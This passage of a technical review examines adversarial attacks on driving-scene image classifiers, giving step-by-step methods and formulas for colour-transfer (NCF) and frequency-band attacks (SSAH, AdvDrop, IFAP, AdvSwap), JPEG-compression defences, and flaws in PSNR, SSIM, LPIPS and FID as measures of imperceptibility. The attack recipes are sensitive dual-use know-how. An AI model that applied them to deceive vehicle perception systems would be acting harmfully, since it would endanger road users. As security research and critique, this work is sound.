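3. Convert the image to CIELAB, and compute a three-by-three matrix T that gives its colours the same spread as the target.
4. Recolour every pixel x with x′ = T(x − μₓ) + μ_H, where μₓ is the image's mean colour and μ_H the target's.
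5. Do this for 50 random targets, run the results through a substitute model, and keep the one that brings it closest to an error or furthest into one.
6. Adjust T in 15 gradient steps to mislead the substitute further, keeping each entry within 0.2 of where it started.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 ten times and keep the best image.

"Spread" in step 3 means the covariance matrix, Σₓ for the image and Σ_H for the target, so T has to satisfy TΣₓTᵀ = Σ_H. Many matrices do. Yuan and colleagues use the one from optimal transport theory:

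T = Σₓ^(−1/2) (Σₓ^(1/2) Σ_H Σₓ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₓ^(−1/2)

For a single coordinate, this is just the target's standard deviation divided by the image's.

The formula applies one T to the whole image, so two pixels of the same colour always change in the same way, whatever objects they belong to. It therefore doesn't give each object a colour suited to its class, as the description suggests. A stop sign that covers half a per cent of the frame contributes only half a per cent of the target, but T still recolours it.

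Suppose the b* values in a mostly grey frame have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the target has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. If b* is treated on its own, the map is b′ = 2b + 5. Asphalt goes from 0 to 5, which is slightly warmer. A yellow lane line goes from 40 to 85, and a blue car from −30 to −55. The method doesn't check whether those colours are plausible for a lane line or a car. The library constrains large surfaces reasonably well but hardly constrains small, colourful objects, which are often the ones that matter in a driving frame.

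### How well NCF works

Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table gives the share that each model misclassified when the attacker had access only to ResNet-18. ViT-S and DeiT-S are Transformers, and the other models are convolutional networks.

| Model | Clean photographs | Hue and saturation shift | ColorFool | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 16.1% | 93.4% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
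| VGG-19 | 11.4% | 46.9% | 27.8% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 37.0% | 22.9% | 66.7% |
| ViT-S | 13.3% | 44.5% | 35.5% | 53.0% |
| DeiT-S | 5.8% | 22.2% | 9.2% | 32.8% |

NCF has no advantage on the model the attacker knows, but it transfers much better to other models. The success rates Yuan and colleagues report include photographs that the models got wrong even without the attack. For VGG-19, the attack itself accounts for about 61 of the 72 percentage points.

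Random library colours, chosen without consulting any model, raised VGG-19's error rate from 11.4 to 30.9 per cent. With Inception v3 as the substitute instead, picking the best of 50 targets raised it to 42.2 per cent, and the full search raised it to 57.7 per cent. Random recolouring therefore accounts for close to half of the increase, because the classifier is unreliable on photographs in unfamiliar colours.

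Defences designed for small perturbations did poorly. A classifier hardened by adversarial training and feature denoising got 60.1 per cent of the NCF images wrong, compared with 19.8 per cent of the clean ones. JPEG compression raised VGG-19's error rate on the attack images from 57.7 to 62.6 per cent, perhaps because it also degrades features the classifier needs. Greyscale conversion did better, lowering the error rate to 37.9 per cent, although the rate on greyscale versions of the clean photographs was already 26.7 per cent.

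The evidence that NCF images look natural also comes from NIMA scores and sample images. NCF's technical score was 4.939, compared with 5.033 for clean photographs. The whole-image shift scored almost the same as NCF, at 4.924, even though Yuan and colleagues describe that attack as prone to colour distortion. They did not use human raters. Fazlija and colleagues later did, and the raters readily recognised NCF images as modified.

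### Cars, traffic lights, signs and lane lines

Parked cars suit recolouring best, because a parked car can plausibly be almost any colour and its colour doesn't change the correct path past it. Repainting one convincingly can still be difficult. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) describes using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to give photographed vehicles realistic new colours. Only 6,028 of 14,040 images passed quality control, though some may have failed for reasons other than unnatural colour.

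Colour alone can mislead some detectors. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), two detectors misclassified a pink coupe as a bus in all or nearly all of a set of generated pictures, and changing the colour to black corrected the error. A third detector made no such errors. The pictures were heavily shrunk and pink coupes are rare, so this is weak evidence about how detectors would classify a red car turned blue at close range.

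With a traffic light, the colour is the answer. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, edit photographs to test traffic-light detectors, and they use two rules for the expected result. If m is the detector, i the image and τ the edit, then

- after adding rain or blur, m(τ(i)) should equal m(i);
- after swapping red and green, m(τ(i)) should equal τ(m(i)).

Under the second rule, the correct answer changes along with the image. If a light is recoloured green and a detector reports green, the detector is right, and an attacker who counts this as a success is mistaken. The recoloured image is also not an adversarial example, because people would no longer give it the same label.

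Recolouring a red traffic light in the image could still cause a crash, because a car that acts on the falsified frame will drive through the real red light. But a person driving from the same video would do so too. The image itself is false, so improving the model's vision would not help.

Recolouring only the lamps of a traffic light would look wrong, because it would put the green lamp at the top. Lu and colleagues therefore turn the whole signal upside down, then blend it back into the photograph. Even so, for each of seven kinds of edit, including the colour swap, graduate students who inspected the images judged between 32 and 56 per cent of them unnatural. Cutting and pasting probably accounts for some of these judgements.

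A blue stop sign is conspicuous, but most drivers would still recognise it by its octagonal shape and printed word, so a model that missed it would be making a genuine error. However, recolouring the sign may not fool the model. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that many detectors rely little on colour, and gives the example of one that accepted a faint sign on a grey background as real.

On American roads, a yellow line separates opposing traffic and a white one separates lanes going the same way. The saturation shift turns a yellow line white. For example, if a line has RGB values of (230, 190, 60), reducing its saturation to zero while keeping its HSV value makes it (230, 230, 230), an ordinary white line. The image still looks natural, but it now shows a road where both lanes go the same way, so a model that treats the far lane as open to the car is correct for the edited image.

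ColorFool protects only the colours of people, plants, sky and water, so it would not protect those of signals, signs or lane lines. A version for driving would have to keep these colours fixed, along with those of brake lights, emergency vehicles and probably school buses, which would remove some of the attacker's best targets. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that yellow dominated the evidence a classifier used to recognise school buses, while colour mattered less for minivans. Recolouring the remaining objects may still be enough for an attack, since *Just Drive* (2021) finds that networks trained to segment street scenes rely too heavily on colour in general.

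### Colour from one frame to the next

NCF draws new random colours for every image, so running it separately on each frame of a video would make the scene flicker. A car could be blue in one frame and red in the next, which would look unnatural even if each frame looked natural on its own. Yuan and colleagues tested only still images.

Fixing the target colours for the whole video would not be enough, because T also depends on the frame. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of b* was 5 and the map doubled every value before adding 5. If colourful traffic raises the standard deviation to 8 and the mean stays at 0, the factor drops to 1.25 and the lane line's b* value falls from 85 to 55. The line's yellow would visibly fade and recover as cars passed.

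The attacker could instead use one T for the entire video. Each object would then keep a steady colour, and the result would resemble footage from a badly adjusted camera. Colours vary somewhat in real footage too, and *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that the colour people assign to a vehicle depends heavily on the lighting and the camera. But a single map, like UniAda's single perturbation, has to mislead the model in frame after frame, and the attacker can choose only twelve numbers (nine in T and three in the mean colour), which allows far less freedom than UniAda has. A single map would probably succeed less often than one fitted to each frame.

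The colours also have to agree between cameras. Cars like those that recorded nuScenes have several cameras, and two neighbouring ones may capture the same vehicle at once. If the attacker alters only the front camera's image, that vehicle can be blue in one image and red in the other, and software could check for the mismatch without the original frame.

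## Confining the change to frequency bands

A recoloured car is easy to spot once the original is beside it. Attackers who work with frequency bands return to the stricter aim of making an image that nobody can tell from the original. They put the perturbation into fine detail, such as the grain of asphalt or the edges of leaves, and try to leave the coarse structure unchanged. This works only if models depend on fine detail and people overlook changes to it.

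### Splitting an image into coarse and fine parts

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes a block of pixels as a sum of cosine patterns, ranging from a flat patch to stripes one pixel wide. For a block of 8 by 8 pixels with values p(x, y), the weight of each pattern is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ p(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

The sum covers all 64 pixels, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The numbers u and v run from 0 to 7 and set how fine the pattern is across and down the block. F(0, 0) is eight times the average pixel value, and F(7, 0) measures the finest vertical stripes. An inverse formula recovers the 64 pixels exactly from these 64 weights, or coefficients.

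Each cosine pattern covers the whole block, so a single coefficient does not show where in the block the detail lies. A wavelet transform keeps track of position as well. The simplest one, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. Suppose the top row of a block is 141, 119 and the bottom row is 131, 113. Apart from a constant factor, the transform replaces these values with

- the average, 126;
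- a left-right difference, 10;
- a top-bottom difference, 4;
- a diagonal difference, 1.

The top left pixel is 126 + 10 + 4 + 1 = 141, and the other three come from the same numbers with some signs reversed. The averages of all the blocks form a half-size copy of the image, which is the low-frequency band. The differences form three high-frequency bands, which hold patterns of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 cycles per pixel. You can split the half-size copy again in the same way. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) does this three times and notes that the coarsest band still preserves the image's colour, brightness and general structure.

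### SSAH: a charge for changing the coarse image

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces the semantic similarity attack on high-frequency components (SSAH). This is a different team from the one behind the texture-weighted distance described earlier. One part of the method misleads the model, and the other hides the change.

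Most attacks push on a classifier's scores for each label. SSAH works one stage earlier, on the feature vector f(x), a list of numbers that the network computes from the image before it scores any label. It measures how alike two images are to the network by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors:

s(a, b) = f(a) · f(b) / (‖f(a)‖ ‖f(b)‖)

The attacker takes a batch of images and alters each one so that its features move away from those of its own original, x, and towards those of the least similar image in the batch, x_far. If x′ is the altered image, the loss to minimise is

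L_SSA = max(0, α s(x′, x) − β s(x′, x_far))

The weights are α = max(0, s(x′, x) − m) and β = max(0, 1 + m − s(x′, x_far)), with m usually set to 0.2. Each weight shrinks as its similarity approaches the goal, so the attacker doesn't keep altering the image for little gain. The loss uses no labels, so the attack also works on images of objects outside the classifier's classes.

To hide the change, SSAH adds a penalty. Let φ(x) be the image rebuilt from its low-frequency band alone, with the three high-frequency bands set to zero. The full problem is

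minimise L_SSA + λ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁

with λ usually 0.1. Luo and colleagues use the Haar wavelet, for which φ simply replaces each pixel with the average of its 2 by 2 block. The penalty therefore charges the attacker for changing block averages and for nothing else. In the block above, raising 141 by 6 and lowering 119 by 6 costs nothing, while raising all four pixels by 1 adds 4 to the norm. An encoder that uses chroma subsampling on the same blocks would erase the colour part of any change that incurs no penalty.

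Luo and colleagues tested the attack against a ResNet-50 classifier, using ImageNet photographs. In the table, low-frequency change is the average difference between φ(x) and φ(x′). FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean the sets are more alike.

| Attack | Success | Low-frequency change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 17.41 | 45.51 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.27% | 0.67 | 12.14 |
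| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 5.67 | 11.28 |
| SSAH without the penalty | 98.56% | 1.05 | 4.63 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 0.06 | 3.90 |

The penalty cuts the low-frequency change by 94 per cent with almost no loss of attack success. But the low-frequency column measures nearly the same thing as the penalty, so a low value there is weak evidence of what people see. FID is a more independent measure, and SSAH has most of its FID advantage even without the penalty. The feature attack seems to account for more of the improvement than confining the change to fine detail does. Luo and colleagues did not ask people to compare the images.

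Confining the change lowers the success rate more when the attack is weaker. With m raised to 0.4, which weakens the attack, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.02 per cent without the penalty to 60.98 per cent with λ at 1.

### AdvDrop: removing detail

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, mislead the model by discarding information that is already in the image. They apply the DCT to blocks of the image, round the coefficients, and transform back. If q is the step size for one coefficient, rounding gives

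F′ = q · round(F / q)

Quantisation rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size q, so a coefficient of 37 becomes 40 if q is 10, and 0 if q is 80. JPEG compression does this with a fixed table of step sizes that saves space while keeping the picture presentable. In AdvDrop, the adversarial loss determines the table, as the research-summary site AI-SCHOLAR explains. The attacker thus coarsens the patterns whose removal most misleads the model. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search for q has to replace it with a smooth function.

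Luo and colleagues found that AdvDrop changed the low-frequency image more than eight times as much as Carlini and Wagner's attack did, and more than ninety times as much as SSAH did, even though "dropping detail" suggests a change confined to fine patterns. Rounding can also be conspicuous in a clear sky, where too coarse a step breaks the gradual change in brightness into visible blocks.

### IFAP: matching the image's own spectrum

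Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP) in IEEE Access in December 2025. Unlike SSAH, it allows changes in every frequency band. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the attacker computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, transforms it with the DCT, and shapes it to an envelope derived from the image's own spectrum. The perturbation should then contain coarse and fine patterns in about the same proportions as the image.

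These proportions are very uneven. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that the amplitude of an image's patterns falls with frequency according to a power law. If amplitude were inversely proportional to frequency, patterns at 0.4 cycles per pixel would have a tenth of the amplitude of patterns at 0.04. Because images have so little fine content, ordinary adversarial grain can stand out, and Doshisha University notes that filters can detect it by its unusual frequency patterns.

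IFAP therefore puts most of its change into coarse patterns, which SSAH is designed to avoid. On the monitor described earlier, 0.04 cycles per pixel is about 1.3 cycles per degree, close to the eye's peak sensitivity, so the picture's own content has to mask the change. Foliage could plausibly do this, but if the attacker matches the spectrum of the whole frame, a perturbation with the texture of trees may also appear in the sky.

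Yoshida and Okuda also devised a score, Freq_Cossim, that measures how closely the perturbation's spectral profile matches the image's. IFAP should score well on it by design. Doshisha University reports that the method also beat existing attacks in structural and textural similarity and was more robust to JPEG compression and blurring. The test images showed house numbers, general objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. The university's announcement gives no figures for these results and mentions no human viewers, so the claim that the perturbations match human perception is still weakly supported.

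### AdvSwap on traffic signs and street scenes

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSwap*, applied the idea to driving images. Their method removes some of the original's fine detail and puts in detail that a classifier associates with another label. It builds on *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022), which exchanges information between the original and a target image in the same way. AdvSwap has four steps:

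1. Start with a plain grey image and alter it, using the signs of the gradients as FGSM does, until the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label that the attacker wants. This is the guide.
2. Apply the wavelet transform to the original and the guide. Each colour channel yields one low-frequency and three high-frequency bands, so each image has twelve.
3. Pass both sets of bands through an invertible network, one whose every step can be undone exactly. It scales and shifts the original's coefficients by amounts that it calculates from the guide's, and the guide's coefficients change in turn.
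4. Transform the original's bands back into an image, and adjust the process to bring the classifier closer to the wrong label while keeping the image close to the original.

If w stands for the original's coefficients and g for the guide's, the exchange in step 3 has the form

w′ = w · exp(β(N(g))) + N(g)

where N is a small network and β keeps the scaling within bounds. No pixel value may change by more than 8 levels.

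Huang and colleagues describe this as swapping high-frequency information, but their penalty for differences from the original doesn't confine the changes to high frequencies. As printed, it gives vertical detail a weight of 2 and every other band, including the low-frequency band, a weight of 1. SSAH, by contrast, penalises only low-frequency changes.

The experiment used 430 traffic signs from GTSRB, ten from each class, and 1,072 pictures in 22 categories from nuScenes. A ResNet-18 classifier, retrained for the task, labelled all of them correctly before the attack. In the table, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the mean squared change in decibels, and higher values mean smaller changes.

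| Images | Attack | Success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Largest change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | SSAH | 93.5% | 52.8 | 0.998 | 0.031 | 5 |
| GTSRB | AdvDrop | 95.6% | 41.3 | 0.975 | 0.211 | 16 |
| GTSRB | AdvSwap | 99.0% | 54.6 | 0.997 | 0.041 | 3 |
| nuScenes | SSAH | 91.4% | 52.1 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 6 |
| nuScenes | AdvDrop | 99.1% | 39.8 | 0.966 | 0.168 | 20 |
| nuScenes | AdvSwap | 98.9% | 54.2 | 0.998 | 0.012 | 3 |

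AdvSwap combines high success with very small changes. Its PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about half a level per value, compared with more than 2 levels for AdvDrop. On nuScenes, the two methods' success differs by about two images. Huang and colleagues claim that AdvSwap has the lowest LPIPS on the traffic signs, but SSAH has a lower LPIPS and a lower error by SSIM. The mean squared errors they list do not match the PSNR values. For AdvSwap on the signs, they give 0.006, which would mean a PSNR of 22 decibels if values run from 0 to 1, or 70 if they run from 0 to 255.

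Much of such a small perturbation may not survive even without compression, because saving the picture rounds it to whole levels.

Huang and colleagues also report that AdvSwap transfers between models, with success rates of 98.13 to 100 per cent on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. A transfer test would use the same perturbed images for every model, but the average L2 norm was 0.687 for VGG-16 and 4.265 for ResNet-50, so the perturbations evidently differed. The success rates appear to come from three separate white-box attacks and are not evidence of transfer.

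### What JPEG compression does to the attack

Huang and colleagues then compressed the attack images before classifying them. They used JPEG at quality 30, which is heavy compression, and Shield, a defence that uses JPEG at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80. The table shows how often the classifier classified the images correctly.

| Attack | GTSRB, no defence | GTSRB, JPEG 30 | GTSRB, Shield | nuScenes, no defence | nuScenes, JPEG 30 | nuScenes, Shield |
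|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 6.49% | 60.82% | 54.57% | 3.69% | 59.66% | 63.83% |
| SSAH | 4.44% | 83.02% | 92.79% | 24.44% | 88.98% | 95.65% |
| AdvSwap | 0.01% | 78.64% | 89.32% | 0.28% | 89.65% | 95.90% |

The table in *AdvSwap* lists recognition accuracy, which rises from near zero to 78.64 per cent on the signs and 89.65 per cent on the nuScenes pictures after JPEG compression. The classifier therefore still misread about 21 per cent of the signs and 10 per cent of the nuScenes pictures, and compression itself may have caused some of those errors. In its text, *AdvSwap* calls the same figures attack success rates and takes them as a sign of resilience. But it also ranks AdvDrop as much more robust than AdvSwap, which makes sense only if lower numbers are better for the attacker.

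The figures without a defence also have problems. The reported accuracy of 0.01 per cent is impossible with 430 signs, where the lowest accuracy above zero is 0.23 per cent. It may be a proportion, meaning 1 per cent, which would fit the 99.0 per cent success rate. The sign accuracies for SSAH and AdvDrop appear to be swapped, since success rates of 93.5 and 95.6 per cent leave accuracies of 6.5 and 4.4 per cent. On nuScenes, SSAH's accuracy of 24.44 per cent doesn't fit its earlier success rate of 91.4 per cent. These problems don't alter the main result, because accuracy rises by more than 50 percentage points for every attack on both sets of images.

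Quantisation explains the rise. Like AdvDrop, JPEG divides each DCT coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. But JPEG's steps are much larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones, because people see fine patterns less well. The table shows two changes of 3 levels to the luma of a mid-grey block. The step sizes come from the example table in the JPEG standard, scaled for quality as in common software.

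| Change to the block | Main coefficient | Step at quality 30 | After decoding | Step at quality 90 | After decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to every pixel | 24 | 27 | About +3 | 3 | +3 |
| Stripes one pixel wide, 3 up and 3 down | 22 | 101 | No change | 12 | About 3 up and 3 down |

At quality 30, the coefficient for the stripes is about a fifth of a step, so it rounds to zero and the stripes disappear. The even tint survives, although its coefficient is hardly larger. Like chroma subsampling, this rounding first removes the changes that people see least. The outcome is less predictable in textured areas, because a small change can push a coefficient already near a rounding boundary to the next step.

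At quality 90 the stripes survive almost intact, so light compression does not defend against changes of 3 levels. Stripes of half a level, AdvSwap's typical change, vanish even at that quality. The attack's success on a real car would therefore depend on whether, and how heavily, the camera system compresses its images.

AdvDrop was the most robust of the three, still fooling the classifier on about 40 per cent of the images after compression at quality 30. This may be because compression can remove added noise but cannot restore the detail that AdvDrop removes. AdvDrop's changes are also several times larger, however, and the test doesn't show which difference explains its robustness. Huang and colleagues could make AdvSwap more robust by giving the classification loss more weight, but this hid the changes less well. They report an FID of 14 for a robust version.

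Standard JPEG quantisation step sizes suit human viewers. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, 2019) describes step sizes redesigned for neural networks, based on how much each of the 64 coefficients varies across images. A defender who tunes the step sizes this way can aim to remove perturbations without discarding the detail the classifier needs.

Luo and colleagues found that SSAH remained effective against a different kind of rounding, which reduces the number of levels each pixel value can take. That defence treats coarse and fine patterns alike, so the result doesn't show whether SSAH would withstand JPEG compression.

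### Which bands models depend on

Luo and colleagues justify SSAH partly by citing research that high-frequency signals, though barely visible, can largely determine a network's predictions. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, had already found something close to the opposite. They used a momentum version of iterative FGSM and applied the DCT to the perturbation for the whole image, 299 pixels wide. A mask then set most of the coefficients to zero:

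masked perturbation = inverse DCT (mask × DCT(δ))

They compared masks that kept the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection, always with the same number of coefficients. The equal number matters because an attack might do better simply by having fewer directions to search. With 128 by 128 coefficients, each mask kept 18.3 per cent of the total. They attacked two ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, plus four leading defences from a 2017 competition that process the image before the adversarially trained classifier receives it.

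At the same L∞ limit, the low-frequency mask consistently beat the other three masks, but an attack with no mask did even better against the ordinary classifier. Restricting the change to low frequencies helped only against defended models, and the four processing defences added almost no protection against low-frequency attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training seldom produces low-frequency perturbations, so models don't learn to resist them.

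If that is right, hardened models should resist high-frequency attacks better, but the results for SSAH are mixed. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SSAH lowered the accuracy of one hardened classifier only from 56.94 to 49.23 per cent. The accuracy of another, trained with a different method, fell from 74.11 to 4.85 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues also found that low-frequency perturbations were visible. With a limit of 16 levels, which was common at the time, they could see the changes whenever the mask kept 128 by 128 coefficients or fewer, though people still recognised what the pictures showed. With 32 by 32 coefficients, the finest pattern has about 0.05 cycles per pixel, or 1.8 cycles per degree on the monitor described earlier, so all the change lies at frequencies that people see well. Comparing bands at equal L∞ limits is therefore unfair, because an attacker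 who wants to stay hidden can make much larger changes in the fine bands than in the coarse ones.

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) comes closer to a fair comparison. It searches for a single perturbation that works on many images, and limits the change in each frequency band by that band's just noticeable difference. Low-frequency perturbations mostly caused patches of false colour, while middle and high frequencies produced less perceptible textures. People still noticed the low-frequency changes more, which suggests that the limits for those bands were too loose. In general, the attack succeeded on more images when it could use more bands, and it did best with all of them. This suggests that confining a perturbation to one band makes it less effective, even when the limits are based on visibility.

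Other researchers doubt that the same frequencies matter for all models. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly a model reacts to each frequency by taking the gradient of its highest score with respect to the perturbation, applying the DCT, and averaging over a data set. Luo and colleagues themselves cite this work as evidence that adversarial perturbations may be neither high-frequency nor low-frequency. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) filtered finished perturbations, added either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part to clean images, and measured how much accuracy fell. The harmful frequencies depended on both the data set and the model. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs 64 pixels wide, most of the harm came from low frequencies.

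Image size may explain part of the disagreement. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so the finest pattern it can hold has 16 cycles across its width. On a picture 299 pixels wide, 16 cycles is about 0.05 cycles per pixel, well inside the band that Sharma and colleagues call low. Two networks could therefore respond to equally fine parts of an object, yet one would appear to depend on high frequencies and the other on low.

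In a single driving frame, a nearby lorry may be 600 pixels wide and a distant sign 20, so the lorry's shape is coarse structure while the symbol on the sign is fine detail. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model could resist hidden perturbations by relying on low frequencies, but in a driving model this would probably make distant signs and pedestrians harder to recognise.

### The finest band at two sizes

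A band is fixed in cycles per pixel, but its visibility depends on cycles per degree. The fitted curve from Wuerger and colleagues gives the following thresholds for the finest wavelet band when the 1,920-pixel-wide frame is viewed on a monitor 60 cm away. The values for normal size are extrapolated. Patterns that cover more of the frame are easier to see.

| Viewing | Finest wavelet band, in cycles per degree | Threshold contrast |
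|---|---|---|
| Normal size | 8 to 17 | 7% to 25% |
| Enlarged four times | 2 to 4 | 2% to 3% |

At normal size, an attacker gains a lot by using this band, because people need several times more contrast to see patterns in it than to see the most visible patterns. Enlarging the frame removes nearly all of that advantage. The 8-level stripes in the earlier example, which have a contrast of 13 per cent, would go unnoticed only at the fine end of the band when viewed at normal size.

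AdvSwap's largest changes, about 3 levels, would have a contrast of roughly 5 per cent if they formed stripes. This is below the thresholds at normal size but above them after enlargement. Its typical change, half a level, would have a contrast under 1 per cent, which is below all the thresholds. If viewers overlook AdvSwap's perturbations, it is probably more because the pixel values change so little than because of the frequency band.

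Software can also change the scale, because many vision systems shrink the camera frame before the network processes it. If the software does this by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, a change that fully satisfies SSAH's penalty disappears, because the penalty keeps those averages constant. The attacker would have to alter the smaller image instead. When that image is shown at full width on the same monitor, its finest band is at 4 to 8 cycles per degree, where people see better.

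Traffic signs present the opposite problem. The norms and PSNR values that Huang and colleagues report are consistent if the norms are squared and the images are 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet-18. Many GTSRB signs are far smaller, so Huang and colleagues must have enlarged them before the attack. A sign enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels has almost no detail in the finest band, which leaves little to swap and little texture to hide a change. Each original pixel also covers 7 by 7 pixels in the enlarged image, so an attacker could not produce patterns that fine by editing the camera's frame and would need access to the image after the software had cropped and enlarged it.

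## How imperceptibility is measured in driving images

The evidence that AdvSwap's changes are hard to see came mostly from PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores, and many researchers report visibility the same way. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, defines imperceptibility as how difficult it is for people to detect a perturbation. The measures it lists include PSNR, SSIM, FID and LPIPS. Software computes these four scores from image files, without any human viewers.

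### PSNR and SSIM

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the largest possible pixel value with the typical size of the change. For an image with d colour values from 0 to 255 and a perturbation δ,

MSE = (1/d) Σ δᵢ²
PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Solving for the root-mean-square (RMS) change gives a number in pixel levels:

RMS = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

On the traffic signs, AdvSwap's 54.6 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.5 levels (255/537), and AdvDrop's 41.3 decibels to about 2.2 levels (255/116). For comparison, rounding an image to whole levels gives about 58.9 decibels.

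PSNR is the L2 norm expressed on a logarithmic scale, and it has the same faults. The faint grain of 8 levels and the nearly white block of 200 levels described earlier both have a PSNR of 30.1 decibels. Every perturbation within an L∞ limit of 8 levels has at least that PSNR, so reporting a value in the low thirties adds little information beyond the limit itself.

SSIM compares the two images one small window at a time. If a and b are the same window in each image,

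SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐb + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average value in the window, σ² is the variance, and σₐb is the covariance, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both images. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5, keep the formula stable in dark or flat windows. Software typically slides a window 11 pixels wide across the image and averages the results.

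The table applies both formulas to four changes of about the same size. The sky has a standard deviation of 1 level, and the hedge has a standard deviation of 40. The grain is grey.

| Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten a mid-grey surface by 8 levels | 30.1 | 0.998 |
| Random grain of 8 levels on smooth sky | 30.1 | 0.49 |
| The same grain on a hedge | 30.1 | 0.98 |
| Add 8 to Cb on a grey wall | 29.7 | 1.000 |

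In the first three rows, SSIM penalises grain heavily on the sky, where people see it, and hardly at all on the hedge, as it should. But the bluish tint in the last row, which people notice at a glance, gets a perfect score because software often computes SSIM on a grey version of the image. A colour photograph even scores 1 against its own greyscale copy. An attacker who works in chrominance therefore gets a high SSIM with little effort. Averaging SSIM over the red, green and blue channels would register the tint, so the score is hard to interpret unless a paper states which version it used.

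Neither formula includes a viewing distance, so the scores stay the same when someone enlarges the frame.

### LPIPS and FID

LPIPS passes both images through a neural network, often AlexNet, and compares what its layers compute:

LPIPS(a, b) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(a)_hw − φ_l(b)_hw)‖²

φ_l(a)_hw is the list of features that layer l computes at position (h, w), scaled to length 1. H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The weights w_l come from human judgements, in which people saw an image patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original.

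These judgements rank distortions but do not establish the point at which people begin to see one, so LPIPS has no natural threshold for "invisible". In their work on L1 attacks, Shirian and colleagues treat a lower LPIPS as evidence of lower measured distortion, not of imperceptibility. They also compare scores on images that both versions of an attack altered successfully. Otherwise, an attack that succeeds only on easy images could look less visible because it failed on the others.

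LPIPS is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks because it is a neural network. An attacker can follow its gradients to an image that looks quite different to people but has a low LPIPS distance from the original. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) demonstrated such attacks in *E-LPIPS* and proposed averaging the distance over many random transformations of the images to make such attacks harder.

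FID uses a network too, but it compares two whole sets of images, A and B:

FID = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + Tr(Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_AΣ_B)^(1/2))

The network Inception v3 turns each image into 2,048 features. μ is the average of these features over a set, Σ is their covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula doesn't compare each altered image with its own original. If a set of driving frames were shuffled so that every frame took another's place, the FID between the original and shuffled sets would be exactly zero.

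FID comes out too high when it is calculated from too few images, because estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes thousands of them. The AdvSwap test had only 430 signs. Standard FID software also resizes each image to 299 pixels across before the network receives it, which removes most of the fine detail from a frame 1,920 pixels wide.

### A small sign in a large frame

Driving frames are large, and the objects that matter in them are often small. Take a sign of 60 by 60 pixels in a frame of 1,920 by 1,080. An attacker damages the sign so badly that its local SSIM falls to 0.3, and leaves everything else untouched. The sign covers 3,600 of the 2,073,600 pixels, so the average over the frame is

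(3,600 × 0.3 + 2,070,000 × 1) / 2,073,600 ≈ 0.999

That score is higher than the 0.997 and 0.998 that AdvSwap achieved on much smaller images, even though anyone who looked at the sign would easily see the damage.

PSNR also averages a change to one sign over the whole frame. If the sign's pixel values change by 40 levels (RMS), PSNR is 16.1 decibels on the sign alone but 43.7 on the whole frame, which is better than AdvDrop's score on the traffic signs. LPIPS has the same problem because it averages over positions. FID resizes the frame, which leaves the sign about 9 pixels wide.

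The sign is nearly 2 cm across on the monitor described earlier, and people look at signs. It would be more honest to report the score of the worst region, or separate scores for signs, vehicles and pedestrians. Scores from cropped signs and from whole frames should not be ranked together.

### Flicker

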